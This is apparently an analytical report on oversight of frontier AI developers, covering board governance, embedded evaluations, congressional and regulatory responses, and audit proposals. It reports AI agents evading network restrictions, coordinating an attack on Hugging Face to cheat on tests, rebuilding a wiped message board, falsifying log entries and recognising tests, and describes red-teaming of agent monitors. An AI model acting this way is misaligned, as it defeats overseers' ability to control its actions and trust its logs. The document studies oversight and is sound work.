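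Two other courts have turned to similar arrangements for Google. In a case brought by the games company Epic, a technical committee supervises an order that opens up Google's app store. According to MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026), Epic complained in July 2026 that the committee had accepted Google's plan to put rival app stores on a page separate from its search results, for reasons that contradicted the trial evidence. The judge could review that decision because Epic, as a party to the case, knew about it and had the money to object. In September a Virginia court ordered Google to make its advertising technology work closely with rivals' products, which the Department of Justice (2026) called "significant behavioral relief". Hale (2026) reported in *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* that Google kept the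 business but must accept an antitrust monitor.

The search remedies may not survive in their present form. In July the government asked an appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October Google asked the court to overturn the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. If Google wins outright, the committee will lose its authority before anyone can judge whether its access to the company's code made a difference.

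## Oversight of frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Google's technical committee is backed by a court judgment, but outsiders have mostly examined frontier AI developers by invitation, on terms the developer could refuse. For the first few years, the companies' own boards held the strongest formal powers over them.

### The board that dismissed its chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, not to investors. No founder could outvote them, unlike at Theranos, where Elizabeth Holmes could outvote the other directors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

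In 2024 Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman the previous November, gave several reasons for the decision on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had more than once given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm found a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, and concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because the directors could have stopped trusting what Altman told them about safety processes without having found a product to be dangerous.

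WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, so they had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and was offering them jobs. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If those who signed had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

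In Bessner and Lorber's terms, OpenAI's directors had tried to punish a general without enough support inside the military. They had published no evidence, perhaps on legal advice, so the employees and investors whose cooperation they needed had little reason to take their side. The board did find out some of what it had not been told and used its heaviest sanction, but the sanction lasted less than a week.

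### A committee and a trust

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman sat on it at first but left that September, when it became an independent committee with the power to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with its concerns. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote this role into the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure.

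The power to hold back a product did a lot to make Volkswagen confess, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used its own power to do so. When the Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, in November 2025, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop work is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer. That is a little harsh, because a committee could win safety improvements by threatening a delay. But outsiders could not tell such a committee from one that never objected to anything.

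Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in the company, and their main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. The trustees supervise the chief executive only indirectly, by choosing some of the directors who oversee him. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Neither the trustees nor the directors they elected are publicly known to have blocked a model.

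### A promise withdrawn, and pauses without one

Anthropic also committed itself, in a 2023 policy, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

Kaplan has a point, since a developer that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But the limit clearly failed the test of durability. Anthropic withdrew it when keeping it began to look like a disadvantage, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

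OpenAI and Anthropic have both since paused or delayed some work anyway. On 18 August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

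These pauses changed what the companies did, at least for a few weeks, but their effect on the technology may be slight. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. More importantly for oversight, the companies chose when to pause and for how long. The pauses are evidence that the companies were cautious, but we can't infer from them whether anyone else could have made the companies stop.

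### An intrusion that the victim noticed

OpenAI's pauses came after a serious failure. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had been getting around network restrictions during training and security tests and communicating across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

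*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most seem to have wanted a way to cheat on OpenAI's test, which included some impossible tasks. No person directed the individual steps. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted the tests, the agents built a new board within days.

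The Decoder reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Alarm oversight worked to some extent here because the victim of the attack had its own security staff and records. The agents' earlier activity had taken place inside OpenAI, where no outsider could have noticed it. In May OpenAI did not yet understand the traffic, so it was not hiding what it knew. A legislator who had asked the company the right question in June might have received an honest but wrong answer. Most of the overseers in earlier cases, by contrast, faced an organisation that understood its own activities.

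Anthropic found similar incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four security tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet without authorisation. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and did not discover the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

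### One evaluator for three weeks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, before the attack. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the March assessment as a pilot. METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents.

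METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to its systems and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic fixed. None badly undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its models. One vulnerability made monitors less likely to examine some of the agents' activity. It was in the company's monitoring, not the model, so an evaluator who tested the model through an outside connection, as most had until then, would probably have missed it.

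METR mentions no request that Anthropic refused. The exercise was limited in size and in who could read the result. Anthropic received a 26-page report, some of Rein's colleagues saw a redacted version, and the public did not get the more detailed findings until May.

METR published those findings with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without human knowledge or permission. This was a very good general warning, but it did not help anyone recognise the particular traffic that OpenAI's engineers were seeing at about the same time.

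### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three agreed on the terms on 29 July. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and 1.2 million message board entries, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

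The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. The agreement also limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their evidence dated from 7 July onwards. The agreement excluded the questions a regulator would probably have asked first: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI's own inquiry was sound, and whether its remedies would work.

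Their access was still valuable. They learned, for instance, that many agents knew the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway. They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications were small and looked like experiments. But overseers who rely on logs normally worry about omissions, such as the FBI's uncounted searches, and here the agents under examination had begun to alter the logs as well.

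Wijk and colleagues made a sensible check for gaps in the transcripts. They took 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not detect anything missing from both. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything.

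The investigators' reliance on OpenAI's software was a bigger weakness. They could not have read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The investigators checked what they could and caught some errors, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

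OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It withheld some details of how the main model had been trained. The investigators wrote that, apart from redactions they had pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, covers the safeguards and remedies that the investigators could not examine. They did not see this account before publication.

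### Longer visits and more redactions

In September 2026 both chief executives promised independent evaluators employee-level access. By then METR had already worked inside both companies.

| Assessment | Staff and duration | Main access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the agent monitoring and security systems | Full report went only to Anthropic |
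| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the attack | Three people, six days | Transcripts, messages, nine researchers | Safeguards and remedies out of scope |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, monitoring settings, about a dozen staff | Did not cover changes made after 21 July |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
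| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months planned | Training, testing and internal use | Access within agreed limits |

The third assessment overlapped with the investigation of the attack. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) assessed how much of the agents' work OpenAI's monitors covered and whether agents could disable the monitors. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not checked this.

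The fourth addressed the most ambitious question, whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

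Readers cannot check METR's conclusion for themselves, so they have to trust its judgement in place of Anthropic's. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible and, if true, also a decent safety argument for the redactions. The arrangement is still better than a secret briefing of eight legislators, because METR could announce its conclusion and list the kinds of evidence it could not show.

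Anthropic also cancelled, partway through, a planned METR review of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion. That figure would help anyone trying to judge whether a promise to slow down is real.

METR doesn't accept payment from the companies, which removes the incentive that corrupted auditors in Gujarat. But it depends on them for future access, and it acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. Google's technical committee has stricter rules about such moves.

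METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a May review, METR (2026) found that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though it could not order Anthropic to act on that view.

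OpenAI began its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the six Apollo staff involved will look for models that try to undermine human control, and that Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged that the pilot gave assessors much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but was glad that OpenAI was running the pilot voluntarily.

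Since OpenAI volunteered the access, it could also decide how much to give. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot may well satisfy that pledge while falling short of Altman's.

### Letters from Congress

Congress learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the companies and the press, and responded first by asking questions. On 3 August, Andy Ogles, a Republican subcommittee chairman, and Delia Ramirez, the panel's senior Democrat, requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). They wanted to know why the company had not identified the activity sooner.

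A week later, House Democrats sent three letters. Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues wrote to OpenAI (*Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026), and he and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic (*Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). In both letters, the lawmakers complained that the company had not released the relevant logs. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked how the agents had escaped and how OpenAI had monitored them.

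The third letter asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with the chief executives under oath. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the signatories had no other way to get them. Democrats were then the minority in the House, and only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule a hearing or compel a witness to attend.

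Both companies replied, OpenAI a week after the deadline. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's answer insufficient because the company still had not released the logs. In his follow-up letter, Casar objected that the outside investigation, which gave "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access, was no substitute for public release. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a further letter on 9 September, which raised the possibility that OpenAI had limited the independent audit.

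Casar was right about the narrow scope, which Fortune (2026) had also reported. But releasing every log would expose attack methods that others could copy, and most legislators could not make sense of a thousand transcripts that three specialists were unable to analyse without AI help. An overseer with subpoena power could have demanded the logs in confidence, hired its own experts to read them, and asked about the safeguards.

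### Subpoenas from states and the FTC

State attorneys general had more power to enforce their demands. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including any complaints or recommendations from staff about safeguards. They warned that a court could punish the company if it didn't. This was a sensible first move, given that Google had let years of internal chats disappear before its antitrust trial.

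Alabama's attorney general then went further, announcing a subpoena demanding that OpenAI respond to an investigation of its safeguards. The press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), is dated 24 August, two days before the outside investigators published their report.

The Federal Trade Commission has also used subpoenas. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

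The FTC is therefore asking for the kind of internal documents that exposed Microsoft's plans for Java, and it can go to court if a company refuses. But its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it may find it easier to show that a company misdescribed its safeguards than that they were inadequate. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its commissioners at will.

### New laws, mostly untested

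Legislators have begun to write duties specifically for frontier developers. The main ones apply only to the largest companies or the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents | Duties from 2 August 2025; power to fine from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents; summarise risks from internal use for the state | In force 1 January 2026 |
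| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | In force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year | Passed in 2026 |

California's law addresses the problem Kwon and Casper raised about models that only a developer's own staff use. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so the state gets regular information but not from an independent source.

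The duty to report incidents has a related gap. A developer normally has 15 days to tell California about a serious incident, but the period starts only when the developer discovers it. OpenAI's engineers saw the traffic in May and did not understand what it meant until July, and a deadline of this kind does not limit such a delay. It could even give a company a small reason not to investigate closely.

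Illinois comes closest to patrol oversight, because its law requires an audit every year. The auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, but many of the law's requirements concern a framework that the developer wrote itself. The developer also hires the auditor, as Facebook and industrial plants in Gujarat did. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance, and it calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models.

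The European Commission can impose much larger fines than California can seek. California's limit is $1 million for each violation, only two and a half times the value of the model use that OpenAI gave its investigators. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could matter even to a very rich company, if it expects the Commission to detect violations and act on them.

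Sorting these powers by use gives a rather different picture from sorting them by strength.

| Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's board can dismiss the chief executive | Used in 2023 and reversed within days |
| OpenAI's safety committee can delay a model | None |
| Anthropic's trust can elect directors | Used several times |
| Outside evaluators can publish criticism | Used, subject to redaction by the developer |
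| State attorneys general and the FTC can demand evidence | Used against OpenAI by Alabama, and against OpenAI and Anthropic by the FTC |
| California and the European Commission can seek or impose fines under the new laws | None |
| New York can penalise developers under the RAISE Act | Not yet in force |

Most of the oversight powers in use are for gathering information. Nearly all the powers that could stop a model or make a violation expensive are untested, and some are too new for their lack of use to mean much. The European Commission, for example, has had the power to impose fines for only four months.

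### A request from the NSA

According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Digg, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' models had been finding weaknesses in encryption methods, and the companies had told the government about them.

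The two companies replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

The NSA is an unusual overseer because it employs some of the world's best cryptographers, who would have little trouble understanding what the companies had found. It also intercepts communications, so it can benefit from weaknesses in encryption. Its request was secret until the newspaper reported it, so neither Congress nor the public could ask whether the agency wanted the pause to protect people's messages or to keep a new way of reading them.

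## How far the record applies to AI developers

The NSA can judge for itself what AI companies discover about encryption. Few other overseers of AI developers have that advantage, and most are more like the legislators, judges and directors in the older cases. The more closely AI developers resemble the organisations overseen in those cases, the more useful the cases are to them.

### Where the resemblance is close

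Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an overseer could keep staff at every one. That makes Microsoft's technical committee, which had an office on the company's campus, a more useful precedent than it would be in an industry of thousands. The small number of companies also makes the Gujarat experiment a less useful precedent, because auditors there worked in a market with hundreds of plants, and losing one client mattered little once a central pool paid them. An evaluator of frontier developers has perhaps five possible hosts, so offending several would leave it with few places to work.

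Frontier developers also depend on very large data centres, which are difficult to hide, but knowing that a site exists does not reveal what it is used for. Members of Congress had heard about the Manhattan Project's sites, and most did not know their purpose. Similarly, an inspector who counts a company's chips can learn how much computing it could do, but not whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model.

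Logs are a better reason for optimism, because a developer can save an AI agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions as text, a much fuller record than officials usually leave. The FBI made fewer improper searches after it changed its software and lawyers began auditing the logs, and that approach should work at least as well for AI agents.

Employees can speak out, as they did at Theranos. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. His warning was about the whole race to build AI, whereas Erika Cheung's letter about Theranos gave inspectors something specific to look for. Kwon and Casper note that California's new law protects some employees who report problems and New York's does not. But in Dyck's study of corporate fraud, legal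 protection alone had no detectable effect, while large rewards seemed to help. Developers are also using AI systems to do more of their research, so fewer people may be able to notice a violation.

AI developers need investors too, and a stock market listing would open them to scrutiny from short sellers and analysts, who exposed many of the frauds in Dyck's study. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months, and argue that investors who have bet on speed will not let developers slow down. Both views can be right, because investors have good reason to expose false accounts but much less reason to expose a danger that falls mainly on other people.

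### Where it breaks down

The surveillance court ruled against the FBI's search procedures in 2018, but Congress did not write the main reforms into law until 2024. An AI developer can replace its models several times in that time. The models its own staff use can change even more often because, as Kwon and Casper point out, they have no fixed releases. The developer can keep retraining them and connecting them to new tools, with no obvious point at which to reassess them. Under the EU's rules, developers themselves decide whether a change is important enough to require a new assessment.

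This pace makes slow court remedies, such as those against Microsoft and Google, a weaker model. As a partial answer, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a range of changes to an AI medical device in advance, so the maker needs a new review only for changes outside that range. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, suggests a similar arrangement for frontier models, with an outsider to enforce the limits.

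Independent expertise is also scarce. When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases, it could bring a physicist who did not depend on their commanders. Many of the people who could assess a frontier model work for a developer, once did, or hope to. Charnock and colleagues warn that the few qualified evaluation groups may have to take staff away from other safety work to place them inside companies. So Zegart's evidence about inexperienced intelligence committees probably applies even more strongly to AI.

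The Joint Committee's closeness to the reactor industry is a warning about governments that buy from the AI developers they oversee. A government that uses a developer's models for defence has its own reasons to oversee that developer leniently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers could tell governments more about their internal models in exchange for energy and better security. Officials would learn more under such a deal, but would also gain a stake in the company's success.

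Every government has a reason to hesitate before restricting its own AI developers, because rivals abroad may not restrict theirs. Colaresi found that democracies with stronger oversight won more disputes, but this is only mildly reassuring because a race to develop technology is a different kind of contest. Arms control is a closer precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. But AI models are harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. States can also leave an agreement, as North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003.

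The most serious difference is that AI developers do not fully understand their own systems. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, and the CIA's officers had described the interrogations in cables, so overseers could eventually get the truth from people or documents. With AI, there may be nobody who knows the truth. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face, although the company's automated tests had not detected a severe problem.

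*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, concludes that the current means of auditing and monitoring AI models, and of investigating incidents, are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. This forecast is based partly on the opinions of 25 experts interviewed for the paper, but they know the methods well and come from developers, government, universities and non-profit groups.

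### Deeks's double black box

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, examines the use of opaque AI systems in national security agencies. Classification already prevents outsiders from seeing how these agencies make decisions. As Deeks explains in an earlier Just Security essay of the same title, if an opaque AI system contributes to a decision, the officials who make that decision cannot fully understand it either.

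In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, Deeks writes that an agency's own lawyers will find it harder to learn what an algorithm weighed than what a human planner weighed. They may also be unable to discover whether a contractor trained the system on data that the government had no right to collect. Influence over the operation then moves from lawyers to the engineers who choose what the system should prioritise. If the system makes a mistake, officials, programmers and contractors can each blame the others.

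She also gives an example that does not involve AI. The intelligence director's office misunderstood how an NSA surveillance tool worked and misdescribed it to the surveillance court. A judge who hears only the government's side is already at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage is greater when the government misunderstands its own technology.

Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk uses of AI in national security through a law modelled on the covert action rules. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, objects that covert action rules cover separate operations, whereas an AI system may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of the system's many outputs should be reported to it, and might lack the expertise to evaluate them. The earlier cases also favour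 an expert committee that can carry out its own inspections, as the atomic energy committee did, over notification rules, which officials evaded in the Iran-Contra affair.

Deeks's argument applies only partly to AI companies. Commercial secrecy is weaker than classification, since a court can order a company to show outsiders its code. The difference shrinks when a developer sells to an intelligence agency, because classification can then cover the developer's work. Deeks hopes technology companies might restrain the agencies they supply. Patel doubts it, given how hard AI companies have pushed for national security agencies to use their products.

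### When disclosure stops being enough

Rost claims more broadly that disclosure works less well as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. Rost compared five ways of governing AI, along with nuclear inspection as a possible model, and identified a different obstacle in each.

| What prevents overseers from understanding | Rost's example | Would disclosure be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Software that predicts reoffending for US courts | Yes |
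| Too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices | Partly |
| Legal principles turned into technical standards | EU AI Act | Partly |
| No reliable way to verify | Nuclear inspection applied to AI | No |
| A system that recognises tests | UK government evaluations of frontier models | No |
| A developer that sets and judges its own rules | Voluntary safety commitments | No |

The fifth obstacle is that AI models, like Volkswagen's emissions software, can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Rost cites research in which frontier models could tell a test from ordinary use with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. An evaluator with complete access to such a model might still be unable to predict how it would behave outside the test. West Virginia University's team avoided this problem with Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor agents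 while they do real work inside the company.

The evidence for Rost's overall pattern is thin. One person made all the ratings, and the most capable AI systems in the sample are also subject to the weakest rules. Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot show whether capability or weak rules explain the pattern. The last row of the table arguably shows a failure of law more than of disclosure, since a legislature could create an outside judge.

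Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. The Volkswagen case supports this, because regulators withheld approval of the 2016 models before the company had explained its software. If overseers fall further behind AI developers, the power to stop an activity should therefore stay useful for longer than the right to information about it.

### How much a sample of logs can reveal

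Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule once in every 10,000 logged runs, and an auditor reads logs chosen at random. The chance that a single log contains no violation is 0.9999, so the chance of missing every violation in n logs is 0.9999ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor has to reduce that figure to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

The auditor therefore needs about 30,000 logs. At five minutes each, reading them would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. This also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. One who recognises only half needs about 60,000 logs, and one who recognises a fifth needs about 150,000. Auditors will probably have to use AI to read this many logs, and how many violations they catch will then depend on a model that may be unreliable.

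An auditor who found no violations in a sample of 30,000 runs could be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate was below about one in 10,000. At a company with ten million monthly runs, there could still be up to about 1,000 violations a month.

Serious incidents may be rarer than that. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic first found three incidents of unauthorised access in roughly 141,000 test transcripts. If each incident appeared in one transcript, an auditor choosing at random would have needed to read about 89,000 of them, or 63 per cent, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Searching for warning signs, such as unexpected internet access, is much quicker but finds only the kinds of violation that someone thought to search for, so a random sample is still useful.

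An auditor who samples the logs, or even reads all of them, cannot find a violation that the system never logged, as with the FBI's uncounted searches. To find unlogged runs, the auditor has to check records that the logging system does not produce, such as those of network traffic or the company's use of computing power.

### Permanent evaluators who publish reports

Charnock and colleagues propose turning the 2026 embedded assessments into a permanent arrangement. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request for information. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee and then to the board. Evaluators could eventually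 take unresolved concerns to a government agency.

Microsoft's technical committee is the best precedent for this kind of access, and the public reports would correct one of the committee's main weaknesses. In the 2026 pilot at Anthropic, the company repaired one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, which suggests that developers will fix some problems quickly.

The most likely failure is that a developer narrows or ends access when the findings become inconvenient, just as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Charnock and colleagues discuss the option of an exit clause that would even let the developer block publication. They accept that this might persuade more companies to take part, but it would suppress the reports the public most needs to see.

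Developers worry that evaluators will learn valuable secrets, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. Company laptops, separate workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce the risk. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival. Hosting evaluators also takes engineers' and lawyers' time.

The legal objection is harder to answer. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer could fear having to hand over an evaluator's findings in the same way. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them bear this risk, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

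### Graded private audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use four levels to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends for the most advanced developers in the near term, auditors get more access to confidential information and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

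The labels would have helped with Facebook, where readers of PwC's favourable conclusion had little idea what PwC had missed. Financial auditing is the obvious precedent, but auditors exposed few of the frauds in Dyck's study and risked losing the client when they exposed one.

AI auditors would face the same pressure if developers chose and paid them, and customers might treat even the lowest audit level as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and creating a body that could withdraw their accreditation. They say other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. The Gujarat results support going further by paying auditors from a common fund, not letting developers choose them, and re-checking their work without warning.

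When developers object to audits on grounds of secrecy, Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. The cost of auditing may be harder to limit, because an audit of a changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when important assumptions no longer hold, and that continuous monitoring be added to the periodic reviews.

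### A named person who can stop the work

Neither evaluators nor auditors could stop a dangerous project. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers name the person responsible for each important decision and record any objections before that person decides. An outside supervisor, paid from a common fund, could then stop a short list of actions, including starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model and letting agents work outside a restricted environment.

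Another proposal is for developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. A growing gap between the two would be a sign that checking was falling behind, though it would not prove that a model was dangerous.

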